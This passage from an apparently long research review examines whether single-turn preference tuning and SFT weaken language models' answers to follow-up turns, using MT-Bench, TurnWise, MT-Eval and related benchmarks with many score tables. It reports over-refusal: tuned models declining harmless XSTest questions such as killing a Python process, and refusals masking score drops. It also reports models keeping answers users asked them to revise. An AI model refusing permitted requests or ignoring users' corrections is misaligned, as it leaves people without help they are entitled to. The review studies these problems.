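The table happens to include a check on noise, because the baseline and the original model should behave almost identically on this test. The baseline is the original model with 12 new tokens, and Bolliger and Jäger state that they did not train it or add segment embeddings or LoRA. MT-Bench prompts contain none of the new tokens. The model could in principle use one in an answer, but each new token starts as the average of all existing tokens. If the output layer treats them the same way, a new token's score as a candidate next word is also an average, and the model should almost never pick it over the best candidates.

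Their drops nevertheless differ by 0.20. The baseline scored 12 points higher on first answers and 4 points lower on second answers. The most likely causes are random word choice, variation in GPT-4o's scoring and small differences in software. Bolliger and Jäger do not give the sampling settings for MT-Bench, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

A single difference is only a rough guide to the noise. If the standard deviation of such differences were below 0.1, a value of 0.20 would be unusual, so the standard deviation is probably at least 0.1. It could easily be larger, since the two runs may have been closer together than usual. If it is 0.2, the widening after SFT is about one standard deviation for SFT itself, close to zero for plain DPO, and about one and a half for each of the two offset models. None of these would normally count as an established effect.

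The true uncertainty is even greater, because this comparison leaves out variation between question sets and between training runs. A second linear model with a different random seed might have scored above 6.5 or below 6.0 on turn two.

The average of the untrained models is also a better baseline for judging SFT. It is 7.950 on turn one and 6.813 on turn two. Compared with this average, SFT raises first-turn scores by only 0.013 and lowers second-turn scores by 0.30. The SFT loss therefore does not depend on which untrained model is used for comparison.

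All six trained models scored lower on turn two than both untrained models, which is harder to attribute to chance. The best of the six, plain DPO, scored 6.625, against 6.788 for the baseline. On turn one, some trained models scored above the untrained ones and others below. The turn-two pattern is the best evidence in the study that the training as a whole hurt follow-up answers. It is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because several of the models share an SFT checkpoint and all of them answered the same questions. It also fits better with an effect that begins in SFT, which is not the effect Bolliger and Jäger proposed.

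### Refusals and a misleadingly small drop

The model without segment embeddings scored 69 points below the baseline on each turn, so both models' scores dropped by the same amount between turns. Compared with the original model, it lost 2.70 on extraction and 1.75 on reasoning. Its answers included the refusals mentioned earlier. A model that declines both the request and the follow-up might score 1 on each, which gives a perfect drop of zero.

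A model's score can also fall more than another's after the first question and still be higher on the second. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which tests models on medical questions from real patients, reports that GPT-5 fell from 75.2 to 59.0 out of 100 between the first question and the next, about twice GPT-4o's drop from 58.2 to 50.2.

Bolliger and Jäger observe that their linear and bilateral models, which had the two largest drops, refused only 2.4% and 5.7% of harmless prompts in their own evaluation. They describe the drop as a trade-off for better-calibrated refusals. But on XSTest, a public benchmark that includes harmless questions with alarming wording ("How can I kill a Python process?"), the same two models were more prone to refuse than two models with smaller drops. They failed to comply fully with 46.5% and 44.4% of the harmless questions, compared with 8.0% for the SFT model and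 16.9% for the three-rank variant.

A few refusals could produce the linear model's result. If it had declined a follow-up that the SFT model answered well, it might have scored 1 where the SFT model scored 8, a loss of 7 points. Three or four such cases would account for the whole 23-point fall. There is no evidence that this happened, and the XSTest prompts used the special tokens while MT-Bench did not. But the model without segment embeddings kept refusing in ordinary chat format, so the change of format does not rule out refusals. The paper does not include a count of refusals on each turn, which would show whether they caused the fall.

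### No direct evidence of refused revisions

Bolliger and Jäger quote the Hawaii rewrite to explain how MT-Bench works, but they do not print any model's answer to it. They do not show any other case of a tuned model keeping text that the user had asked it to change. The only MT-Bench answers they describe are the refusals of the model without segment embeddings, which has one of the smaller drops. They do not report a separate score for revision requests.

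Each model worked from its own conversation history, so errors carried over from the first answer are another possible cause. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes conversations in which a detail the model had invented early on led to a wrong final answer. It also reports that when a user revealed a maths problem piece by piece, removing the model's earlier answers from the input partly restored scores. Bolliger and Jäger did not run a comparable test with the first answer removed or replaced.

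The study's design also limits how far the result could extend. The researchers tuned one eight-billion-parameter model with LoRA rather than updating all of its weights. They trained each version once, used GPT-4o as the only judge for MT-Bench and ran no significance tests, and they acknowledge all of this. Their preference pairs were also unusual, because most teach a model which of several conflicting instructions to obey. Ordinary preference data, in which a person picks the more helpful of two answers, might have a different effect on follow-ups.

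Bolliger and Jäger did not test the part of the explanation that concerns single-turn data, because all of the tuned models learned from single exchanges. To find out whether this caused the decline, they would have needed to train another model with the same loss function on a similar number of pairs, including some that end a longer conversation.

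## Do other models tuned on single-turn data lose ground on turn two?

Some do, but the lowest turn-two scores came from models trained with SFT rather than preference tuning. In results from 2024, two chat models went through several rounds of single-turn preference tuning, once with each of two methods, and all four final turn-two scores were within 0.15 points of their starting values. Among models that learned to chat only through SFT on single exchanges, one scored only 2.9 on turn two.

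*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used preference tuning on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (He, Yuan and Gu, 2024) used it on Mistral-7B-Instruct. *Selective Reflection-Tuning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the I-SHEEP study (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Orca 2* (Mitra and colleagues, 2023) used only SFT. All five studies tuned on single exchanges.

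The table shows the final round for each preference-tuned model. Brackets show the change from the starting model's score when that model could already chat. The other models started from raw pretrained models, for which the studies give no MT-Bench score.

| Tuned model | Starting model | Training | Turn one | Turn two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding, round 4 | Llama 3 8B, chat | Iterative DPO | 8.381 (+0.243) | 7.675 (−0.072) |
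| Meta-Rewarding, round 4 | Llama 3 8B, chat | Iterative DPO | 8.738 (+0.600) | 7.838 (+0.091) |
| Mistral, round 3 | Mistral 7B, chat | Iterative DPO | 7.61 (−0.47) | 7.25 (+0.05) |
| Mistral, accelerated, round 3 | Mistral 7B, chat | Iterative DPO | 7.72 (−0.36) | 7.33 (+0.13) |
| Rewritten WizardLM data | Vicuna 7B, chat | SFT | 7.063 (+0.494) | 5.975 (+0.387) |
| Rewritten WizardLM data | Llama 2 7B, pretrained | SFT | 6.538 | 4.588 |
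| Rewritten Alpaca data | Llama 2 7B, pretrained | SFT | 6.653 | 2.888 |
| Orca 2 | Llama 2 13B, pretrained | SFT | 6.69 | 5.60 |
| I-SHEEP, round 3 | Qwen-1.5 72B, pretrained | SFT | 8.34 | 7.60 |
| I-SHEEP, round 4 | Qwen-1.5 72B, pretrained | SFT | 7.43 | 3.48 |

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Wu and colleagues report a turn drop of 0.41 for untuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while Bolliger and Jäger report 1.04 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a closely related model of the same size. The changes in brackets are more informative because each compares two models from the same study. All of these models are much weaker than current ones, so the results are better evidence of what a kind of training can do than of how today's chat models behave.

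### Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding

In iterative DPO, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge or reward model scores them, and a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer become a preference pair. Training on these pairs produces the model for the next round. Wu and colleagues had the model score its own answers. In each round, they used 5,000 prompts, generated seven answers per prompt, and averaged eleven scores per answer.

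The paper compares Self-Rewarding, which trains only on pairs of answers, with its own method, Meta-Rewarding, which adds pairs of judgements in the first two rounds. To make a judgement pair, the model compares two assessments it wrote of the same answer, and the better one becomes the chosen text. This should make the model a better judge and so improve the answer pairs in later rounds. Before the first round of either method, a short SFT stage trained the model to score answers.

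Both methods improved single answers. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the original model won 22.9% of comparisons after a correction for length. The final Self-Rewarding model won 35.5% and the final Meta-Rewarding model won 39.4%. The training was therefore strong enough to change the model's behaviour, and Wu and colleagues ran MT-Bench to check whether it had reduced the model's conversational ability.

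| Model | Turn one | Turn two | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.319 | 7.911 | 0.408 |
| After SFT | 8.138 | 7.747 | 0.391 |
| Self-Rewarding, round 1 | 8.144 | 7.671 | 0.473 |
| Self-Rewarding, round 2 | 8.200 | 7.588 | 0.612 |
| Self-Rewarding, round 3 | 8.231 | 7.734 | 0.497 |
| Self-Rewarding, round 4 | 8.381 | 7.675 | 0.706 |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 1 | 8.263 | 7.725 | 0.538 |
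| Meta-Rewarding, round 2 | 8.794 | 7.595 | 1.199 |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 3 | 8.731 | 7.950 | 0.781 |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 4 | 8.738 | 7.838 | 0.900 |

Wu and colleagues write that Self-Rewarding typically loses more than 0.2 on turn two, while Meta-Rewarding loses no more than 0.1. The first figure is relative to the original model, so it includes the SFT stage. By round 4, the Self-Rewarding model had lost 0.236 on turn two, of which 0.164 came from SFT and only 0.072 from the four rounds of preference tuning. As in Bolliger and Jäger's study, much of the turn-two loss came before preference tuning, but here SFT lowered scores on both turns by about the same amount.

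A loss of 0.072 could depend on a single answer. The SFT model's turn-two mean of 7.747 equals 612 points divided by 79 but cannot be the average of 80 scores in whole or half points, so one score appears to be missing. If the missing answer had scored 1, the mean would have been 7.663, and the final Self-Rewarding model would have scored slightly higher than the SFT model.

The claim that Meta-Rewarding loses no more than 0.1 on turn two is true of its final model but not of every round. After round 2, its turn-two score was 0.316 below the original model's. That round also had the study's largest drop from turn one to turn two, 1.199, which was about three times the SFT model's. But about four-fifths of the increase in that drop since SFT came from better first answers, whose score rose by 0.656, while the score for second answers fell by 0.152.

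In round 3, Wu and colleagues stopped using pairs of judgements and trained only on pairs of answers. The turn-two score rose by 0.355, the largest change on that turn in any round of either method. If learning to prefer one first answer over another made a model less likely to revise its answers when asked, training only on such pairs should not have helped follow-ups this much. The gain is also hard to explain as recovery from harm done by the judgement pairs, because Self-Rewarding never used them, yet its turn-two score also fell in rounds 1 and 2 and rose in round 3. Both methods then lost a little in round 4. Chance is a likely explanation for most of these small, inconsistent changes.

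### A narrower drop on Mistral

He and colleagues also used iterative DPO, but had a separate reward model, PairRM, rank the answers. Their prompts came from UltraFeedback, which Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, describe as a single-turn dataset. Over three rounds, the turn-one score fell from 8.08 to 7.98, 7.80 and then 7.61. The turn-two score rose from 7.20 to 7.29 in the first round and ended at 7.25. The drop between turns narrowed from 0.88 to 0.36, mostly because first answers got worse.

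He and colleagues suggest a reason for the worse first answers. The prompts were not designed for mathematics or coding, and the model never saw correct answers to such problems. They therefore also report averages over the five MT-Bench categories other than mathematics, coding and reasoning. Because every category has the same number of questions, the two sets of averages also give the mean for those three:

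$$\text{mean of three} = \frac{8 \times \text{mean of eight} - 5 \times \text{mean of five}}{3}$$

| Model | Five categories, turn one | Five categories, turn two | Other three, turn one | Other three, turn two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9.42 | 8.86 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 9.23 | 9.04 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Accelerated, round 3 | 9.69 | 9.44 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

Most of the loss on turn one was in mathematics, coding and reasoning, where the mean fell by about 0.9. With ordinary iterative DPO, second answers improved by 0.18 in the five categories that include writing and roleplay, where many of the rewrites would probably be found. Revision resistance would be expected to lower these scores, though longer answers may have helped raise them. The model's average answer on AlpacaEval 2 grew from 1,676 to 2,736 characters, and a judge that favours length could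 have rewarded that on both turns.

The accelerated version is a stronger test because it pushes the model further in the direction of preference tuning. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the model after one round of DPO and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ the model after the next. Before starting another round, He and colleagues extrapolate from the change between them:

$$\log \pi_{\text{next}} = \log \pi_{\text{new}} + \alpha\left(\log \pi_{\text{new}} - \log \pi_{\text{old}}\right)$$

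This leaves out a term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the next round begins 30% beyond the point training had reached. In practice, the same step is applied to the model's weights. If each round taught the model to hold on to its answers, the extra step should have strengthened that tendency. Instead, the accelerated model has the highest turn-two score in the study, at 7.33, and its second answers in the five categories gained 0.58. Its overall advantage over ordinary iterative DPO is only 0.08, so the result is better read as finding no harm than as showing improvement.

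Over the course of preference tuning, the drop in score from turn one to turn two widened by 0.51 in one of the final Meta-Rewarding and Mistral models and narrowed by 0.52 in the other. Under the spread assumed earlier for 80 questions, each change is about 1.3 standard errors from zero. The two changes differ by about 1.8 standard errors, which suggests that the effect varies between recipes but does not establish it. In both models, the turn-one score changed much more than the turn-two score, unlike in Bolliger and Jäger's linear-offset model.

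Hong and colleagues used yet another recipe. Their method, ORPO, combines SFT and preference tuning in one stage, and they applied it to a pretrained Mistral model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1 - P(y)}$$

where $P(y)$ is a per-token average of the answer's probability and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the preference term. Their two Mistral models averaged 7.23 and 7.32 on MT-Bench without any multi-turn training data. Hong and colleagues do not report the turns separately, but the average still limits how bad turn two could be. A model with an average of 7.32 and a perfect 10 on turn one would score 4.64 on turn two, and any lower turn-one score means a higher turn-two score. With a turn-one score of 8, for example, turn two would be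 6.64. So a model that started from pretraining and saw only single exchanges avoided the worst results in the first table, even with preference tuning as part of its training.

Hong and colleagues also compared a weak preference term ($\lambda = 0.1$) with a strong one ($\lambda = 1$). The strong term made the model worse at extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better at roleplay, the humanities, and science and engineering. These results, like Bolliger and Jäger's extraction losses, suggest that pushing the chosen and rejected answers further apart may generally make a model worse at questions with definite answers, whichever turn they come in.

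### Weak second turns after SFT alone

Li and colleagues tried to improve existing collections of instructions and answers. They had a stronger model, such as ChatGPT, criticize and rewrite each example, then used statistics from the model they planned to tune to decide whether to keep the new version. They then used SFT, with no preference tuning, to train Llama 2 7B on about 37,000 examples from Alpaca or 46,000 from WizardLM, another public collection.

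The Alpaca and WizardLM models scored about the same on turn one, 6.653 and 6.538, but on turn two they scored 2.888 and 4.588. (The Alpaca model's published overall score, 4.891, does not match its two turn scores. It implies about 3.13 on turn two, which is still extremely low.) Li and colleagues attribute the weak second turns to the lack of multi-turn data. That may well be part of the reason, but neither dataset contained conversations, so it cannot explain the 1.7-point difference between the models. Unless that difference is due to chance, the content of the single exchanges must have mattered too.

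To test their explanation, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna 7B, which had already learned from user conversations, on the WizardLM data. Its scores rose on both turns, with second answers going from 5.588 to 5.975, so single-turn SFT did not erase what the model had learned about conversation. The tuned Vicuna also scored higher than the model that received the same data straight after pretraining, by 0.525 on turn one and 1.387 on turn two. Vicuna had seen more data overall, which probably explains some of the advantage on both turns, but the larger gain on turn two suggests that the conversations in particular helped.

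Earlier training on conversations may also explain why the preference-tuned models held up well. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct could already hold a conversation before Wu et al. and He et al. tuned them. The 13-billion-parameter Orca 2, which went from pretraining to SFT without training on conversations, scored 1.09 lower on turn two. That drop is larger than in any of the final preference-tuned models, though the scores come from different studies.

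The I-SHEEP results complicate this account. Liang and colleagues started with pretrained Qwen-1.5 72B and had it write about 10,000 instructions and answers, using a small set of human examples as a guide. The model then rated its own examples, and the researchers discarded those with low ratings and used the rest for SFT. The tuned model wrote the examples for the next round. Each round of SFT started from the original pretrained model, so only the training examples changed between rounds and damage to the weights could not build up.

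After round 3, the model scored 8.34 on turn one and 7.60 on turn two, so a pretrained model can learn to give good second answers from single exchanges alone. After round 4, the scores fell to 7.43 and 3.48. Liang and colleagues suggest that training on single-round dialogues likely caused the fall, but this cannot be the whole explanation because the round-3 data were also single-round. Something in the new examples must have caused the fall, or at least made the model more sensitive to the lack of conversations. The choice of examples also had a large effect in round 1, where the model trained on filtered data averaged 6.43 over both turns and one trained on unfiltered data averaged 7.82.

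Tests of single answers did not detect the collapse. Between rounds 3 and 4, the model's AlpacaEval score rose from 10.51 to 11.22, and its accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, rose from 41.22% to 42.14%. A developer who looked only at these results would have chosen the round-4 model.

The drop is also too large to come from revision requests alone. Suppose each failed second answer scores 1 and the rest still average 7.60. For the mean to fall to 3.48, about 50 of the 80 answers would have to fail. If only 20 of the follow-ups were pure revision requests, as in the earlier example, at least 30 of the failures would be on other kinds of follow-up, including new problems where the model had no earlier answer to stick to.

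## Does the gap remain when both settings ask the same question?

The gap remains for most models when both settings ask the same question, although single-turn preference tuning narrowed it in an experiment on Olmo 3 7B, an open model. MT-Bench cannot show whether the gap remains, because its follow-ups are different tasks from its opening requests and may be harder. A matched comparison gives a model the same final request twice, once alone and once at the end of a conversation, so the request's difficulty cannot explain a difference between the two answers.

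### The TurnWise comparison

In *TurnWise*, Graf and colleagues took their final requests from AlpacaEval, the single-turn test mentioned earlier, and put each at the end of a conversation with up to eight user turns. The earlier user messages are machine-written questions on related topics. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers, so every tested model receives the same history. In one conversation, the user asks for memorable game-winning plays, and the answer includes Michael Jordan's last shot for the Chicago Bulls. The user then asks the model to describe, as a sports commentator, the winning play in the final seconds of a championship game. The model answers this last request both with and without the earlier conversation.

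GPT-4.1 judges which of two answers is better, and its choices are used to calculate two scores. The reference score is based on comparing the tested model's in-conversation answer with GPT-4 Turbo's answer to the request alone, with a correction for length, as in AlpacaEval. Subtracting this score from the model's AlpacaEval score therefore gives the gap between the two settings. For the self-comparison, GPT-4.1 compares the in-conversation answer with the tested model's own answer to the request alone.

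If the earlier conversation made no difference, the two answers in a self-comparison would be like two attempts at the same request, and each would win about half the time. A score below 50% therefore means the judge tends to prefer what the model writes without the conversation. A score above 50% is also possible, since the earlier turns may help the model.

| Model | Reference score, in conversation | Reference score, alone | Self-comparison |
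|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 48.9 | 49.7 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.1 | 83.5 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 83.5 | 88.5 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7 | 16.3 | 40.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 52.4 | 60.1 | 34.0 |

Olmo 3.1 32B's conversational answers lost to its single-turn answers about two times in three. GPT-5 Chat is a far stronger model, but its conversational answers also clearly lost, so general ability does not prevent the gap. Qwen 3 8B did slightly better in conversation. If the test uses all 805 AlpacaEval requests, each model's conversational win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The results for Qwen 3 8B and GPT-5.2 are then compatible with no effect, while the other four models' win rates are well below 50%.

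The reference score and the self-comparison do not always agree. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bolliger and Jäger later tuned, did slightly better against GPT-4 Turbo in conversation than alone, yet its answers in conversation lost 60% of comparisons with its answers to the question alone. GPT-4.1 lost 58% of its self-comparisons, although its gap on the reference score was less than one point. Length may explain part of the apparent loss, because only the reference score corrects for it. If a model writes less when the conversation has already covered some of the material, a judge that favours longer answers will mark it down in the self-comparison.

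### Before and after preference tuning

The training experiment in *TurnWise* addresses preference tuning more directly. Graf and colleagues started from the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B and applied DPO using only single-turn preference pairs. In other runs, they added synthetic conversations, either to the preference data or as further SFT.

They made most of these conversations by having GPT-4.1 write earlier user messages for an existing request. These messages either paraphrased the request or asked about something related. They also included "self-talk", in which a language model also plays the user and may amend an instruction, ask for clarification or build on an answer. For the preference pairs, a strong model such as GPT-4.1 wrote the chosen answer, and a weak one such as GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the rejected answer.

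They also repeated the training with the added conversations cut to a single user turn, to measure how much of any gain comes from having more chat data of any kind. In the table, the gap is the reference score when the question is asked alone minus the reference score when it is asked in conversation. IFEval measures instruction-following, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Training | In conversation | Alone | Gap | Self-comparison | IFEval | MMLU |
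|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.0 | 23.9 | 13.9 | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| SFT, plus 10,000 cut to one turn | 16.9 | 25.5 | 8.6 | 40.2 | 73.0 | 59.7 |
| SFT, plus 10,000 conversations | 20.7 | 25.6 | 4.9 | 41.9 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| SFT, plus 20,000 conversations | 22.2 | 24.8 | 2.6 | 42.7 | 75.6 | 62.7 |
| Single-turn DPO | 37.4 | 42.8 | 5.4 | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| DPO, plus 10,000 cut to one turn | 38.6 | 50.1 | 11.5 | 38.9 | 83.4 | 68.0 |
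| DPO, plus 10,000 conversations | 38.7 | 44.9 | 6.2 | 40.9 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
| DPO, plus 20,000 conversations | 43.4 | 44.7 | 1.3 | 44.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

Single-turn DPO raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by 18.9 points on requests asked alone and by 27.4 points on the same requests in conversation. The gap between the two settings shrank from 13.9 to 5.4 points, and the self-comparison rose from 30.1 to 35.0. If preference tuning on single messages generally damaged a model's answers later in a conversation, the gap should have widened and the self-comparison should have fallen. The SFT model handled conversation worst, consistent with MT-Bench, where it also had the lowest turn-two scores.

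DPO did not close the gap, however. With a self-comparison score of 35.0, the model's single-turn answer still won about 65% of the time. Adding 20,000 conversations to the preference data raised the score to 44.2 and narrowed the gap to 1.3 points. Most of that change came from better answers in conversation, which gained 6.0 points against GPT-4 Turbo, while answers to single-turn requests gained 1.9.

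More chat data accounts for part of the improvement. Adding 10,000 examples raised the self-comparison after DPO by 5.9 points when they were whole conversations and by 3.9 when they were single turns. In SFT, single turns produced 10.1 of the 11.8 points gained. The content of the extra examples mattered along with their format, as it did for the Alpaca and WizardLM models.

The DPO run with extra single turns also has the widest gap of the four DPO models, at 11.5 points, even though its answers in conversation were slightly better than those of plain single-turn DPO. The gap is wider because its answers to requests asked alone improved far more, from 42.8 to 50.1. Oddly, the self-comparison improved too, although a model's answers in conversation should lose to its single-turn answers more often when the single-turn answers have improved more. The length correction may again be responsible,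 or it may be chance.

Adding the conversations during SFT harmed the model's other abilities more than adding them during DPO. Adding 20,000 during DPO barely changed IFEval and MMLU scores, while adding the same number during SFT lowered IFEval by 5.7 points and MMLU by 4.0. The conversational format probably didn't cause the drop, because examples cut to one turn lowered IFEval about as much and MMLU more. Graf and colleagues suspect the cause was the quality of the synthetic answers, which matters less in DPO because the chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one. They recommend adding such data during preference tuning, or using a strong model to write it.

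All of these figures come from single runs. If there were 805 requests and the two scores are independent, the rise from 30.1 to 35.0 is about two standard errors, and the rise from 35.0 to 44.2 is nearly four. These estimates don't account for differences between training runs. The narrowing of the gap from 13.9 to 5.4 is harder to dismiss, since the answers in conversation went from winning 10% of comparisons to 37%.

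The main limitation here is that TurnWise contains no revision requests. Every final request is self-contained so that it can also be asked alone. For example, the commentator's description of a winning play does not depend on what GPT-4 Turbo wrote about Michael Jordan. A model that ignored the whole conversation, or one that refused to rewrite anything, could therefore still score 50%. Like any test with a fixed history, TurnWise also cannot detect a model's attachment to its own text. The Olmo experiment is good evidence that single-turn DPO does not cause a general loss of conversational ability, but it does not show whether the tuned model would have rewritten the Hawaii post.

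### Adding constraints one at a time

*MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier benchmark with a matched design that comes closer to revision. It has 168 dialogues with 1,170 turns in all. In the refinement dialogues, the user sets a task about a document and then adds a constraint in each turn, so the model has to redo its answer to meet all the constraints so far. For the single-turn version, GPT-4 condensed the accumulated instructions into one message. Questions that build on the model's previous answer have no single-turn version, because they have no clear equivalent without that answer.

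All eleven models scored lower on refinement in conversation than in a single turn, by between 0.16 and 0.92 points out of 10. GPT-4 fell from 8.46 to 7.85. Vicuna v1.5 and Llama-2-chat allow a rough comparison of training methods because both come from Llama 2. Vicuna's developers used only SFT, on user conversations, while Meta followed SFT with preference tuning using reinforcement learning.

| Model | Refinement, single-turn | Refinement, in conversation | Loss |
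|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 5.60 | 5.31 | 0.29 |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 7.00 | 6.20 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna 13B | 6.66 | 6.37 | 0.29 |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 7.29 | 6.37 | 0.92 |

The preference-tuned Llama-2-chat models lost about three times as much as the Vicuna models. Of the matched comparisons, this one is the most favourable to the revision-resistance claim, but its support is limited. In conversation, Llama-2-chat was still better than Vicuna at 7B and level with it at 13B, so a user who wanted refinements had no reason to prefer Vicuna. The two families also differ in their SFT data, and Meta's preference data included multi-turn conversations, so the larger loss cannot be attributed to single-turn preference pairs.

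Much of the loss in weaker models seems to come from their own earlier mistakes. When Kwan and colleagues replaced the models' previous answers with checked answers from GPT-4, Vicuna 13B's refinement score rose from 6.37 to 7.15, which is higher than its single-turn score. GPT-4's own score hardly changed. The gain does not come only from removing errors, because good earlier answers also serve as worked examples. In many refinement dialogues, though, a model picked the wrong paragraph of the document in the first turn and then applied each new instruction to that paragraph. The user never told the model that it had the wrong paragraph, although the repeated error looks like resistance to correction.

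The researchers also read 200 of the answers with the largest losses across the benchmark. They attributed 96 to errors carried over from earlier turns and 99 to a failure to follow earlier instructions. The same score therefore drops for two nearly opposite reasons, keeping an old answer and forgetting an old instruction.

### Separating rewording from spreading

Condensing several messages into one changes both their wording and their arrangement, and either could affect the score. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) separated these effects in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete instructions into short pieces and tested 15 models on six tasks, including coding, database queries and school mathematics.

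One problem asks how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he can build 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The model receives this in three forms:

- the original problem in one message;
- the pieces listed as bullet points in one message;
- the pieces revealed one at a time, beginning with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?"

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, state the condition that makes such a comparison fair. If $I(\cdot)$ is the task-relevant information in a message, $q$ is the single message and $u_1, \dots, u_N$ are the user's turns, then

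$$I(q) = \bigcup_{i=1}^{N} I(u_i)$$

Together, the turns must contain exactly what the single message contains. The bullet-point version meets this condition and uses the same wording as the conversation. Comparing it with the original problem therefore isolates the effect of rewording, and comparing it with the conversation isolates the effect of spreading the information over turns.

On average, models kept 95.1% of their original performance with the bullet points and 61% in the conversations. Rewording thus explains about 5 points of the 39-point loss, and spreading the request over several turns explains the other 34. Llama 3.1 8B kept 91.6% with the bullet points and 62.5% in the conversations. The conversations were the more lenient test, because the model could answer more than once and passed if any attempt was right.

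The loss did not appear in every task. When each turn supplied two more sentences of a German document to translate, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as when they received the whole document at once. The old translation stays correct when new sentences are added, so the model only has to extend it. In the problem about snowballs, a new fact about melting makes any earlier answer wrong. Laban and colleagues therefore expect the loss in tasks where new information changes the whole solution, which are also the tasks where a model has to revise.

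One of their variations resembles the TurnWise comparison. At the end of the conversation, the user restated all the information in one message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6% over four tasks, compared with 59.1% without the restatement and 90.9% when it received the bullet points alone. Even a complete final request therefore did not fully undo the effect of the earlier turns, which included the model's own wrong attempts.

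Laban and colleagues think that models often answer too early, fill in missing details with guesses and then rely on those answers. On coding and mathematics, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation's turns and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. This is consistent with a model sticking with a bad first answer, but also with one that answers hastily throughout. The study tested finished chat models, so it cannot show whether preference tuning contributed.

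### When the user changes a requirement

None of these three designs centres on a user who replaces one requirement with another. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) included such changes in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*. They took existing test problems and invented a conversation history leading up to each one. The user reveals some details late, corrects others, and switches from related tasks, but the final task is always the original problem. GPT-5.5 solved 99.0% of 200 school mathematics problems presented alone and 80.5% after six such steps. The history mixed all three kinds of step, so the drop does not show how much the corrections alone reduced accuracy.

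*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* does isolate them. It presents the same 414 tasks both as conversations and as single messages. One single-message version states the revised task directly, for example a purchase of 2 bags. Another states the original task, with 4 bags, and then has the user propose and accept a change to 2. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models.

| Version of the task | One message | Conversation |
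|---|---|---|
| Original task, no change | 91.73 | 55.43 |
| Revised task, stated directly | 90.85 | – |
| Original task, then an accepted change | 85.11 | 49.88 |
| Original task, with two neutral questions added | – | 51.00 |

The revised tasks were barely harder than the originals when stated directly. Having to apply a change lowered accuracy by 5.74 points in a single message and 5.55 points in conversation. Revision resistance cannot explain the loss in a single message, because the model has not yet given an answer that it could keep. The cause must be something simpler, such as confusion between two numbers that both appear in the text. In conversation, two neutral questions that changed nothing lowered accuracy by only 1.12 points less than the change did.

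## Do tuned models repeat answers they were asked to change?

Some tuned models do repeat answers they were asked to change, but the clearest cases come from single-turn reinforcement learning rather than preference tuning. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* found that models gave fewer distinct answers after such training, even when the user kept telling them to try again. By contrast, in the experiment that best isolates preference tuning, the model gave up more of its correct answers after DPO when a user objected to them. That experiment did not include rewrites, so it does not settle the Hawaii case.

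### Measures of revision

Much of the comparison between two answers can be done by counting. Suppose the second answer to the Hawaii request has 12 sentences. Nine begin with the letter A, the other three are identical to sentences in the first post, and Waimea Canyon is no longer mentioned. A short program can count the sentences that follow the rule and those the model copied, and it can search for the names of the three places. A judge model might give only an overall score, such as 5 out of 10.

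The strictest measure of repetition is the share of revisions that exactly match the previous answer. It doesn't count revisions that change one word and leave the fault in place. For problems with a short final answer, researchers can instead divide the number of distinct answers by the number of attempts. A model that answers 12, 12, 15, 12 and 15 has given two distinct answers in five attempts, a ratio of 40%. This ratio doesn't measure quality, so a model that gives five different wrong answers scores 100%.

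If an answer has many parts and the correct version of each is known, two further ratios separate keeping from changing. Let $C_t$ be the set of parts that are correct in answer $t$, and $F_t$ the set of wrong parts that the user's feedback points out. Then

$$\text{kept} = \frac{|C_t \cap C_{t+1}|}{|C_t|}, \qquad \text{taken up} = \frac{|F_t \cap C_{t+1}|}{|F_t|}$$

In *In-Place Feedback*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) measure both how much of the correct content a model keeps and how much of the feedback it applies. A model that resubmits its old answer unchanged keeps all the correct parts but applies none of the feedback, while one that starts again from scratch may fix every error the user mentioned but spoil parts that were right.

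### Repetition after single-turn reinforcement learning

The "Try Again" study compared released models with their starting models. Other developers had trained the released models using rewards based on checked answers, not preference tuning. The table shows the share of answers that the model had not given earlier in the conversation.

| Model size | Training algorithm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
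| 32B | DAPO | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| 7B | PPO | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| 1.5B | Dr. GRPO | 38.0% | 15.4% |
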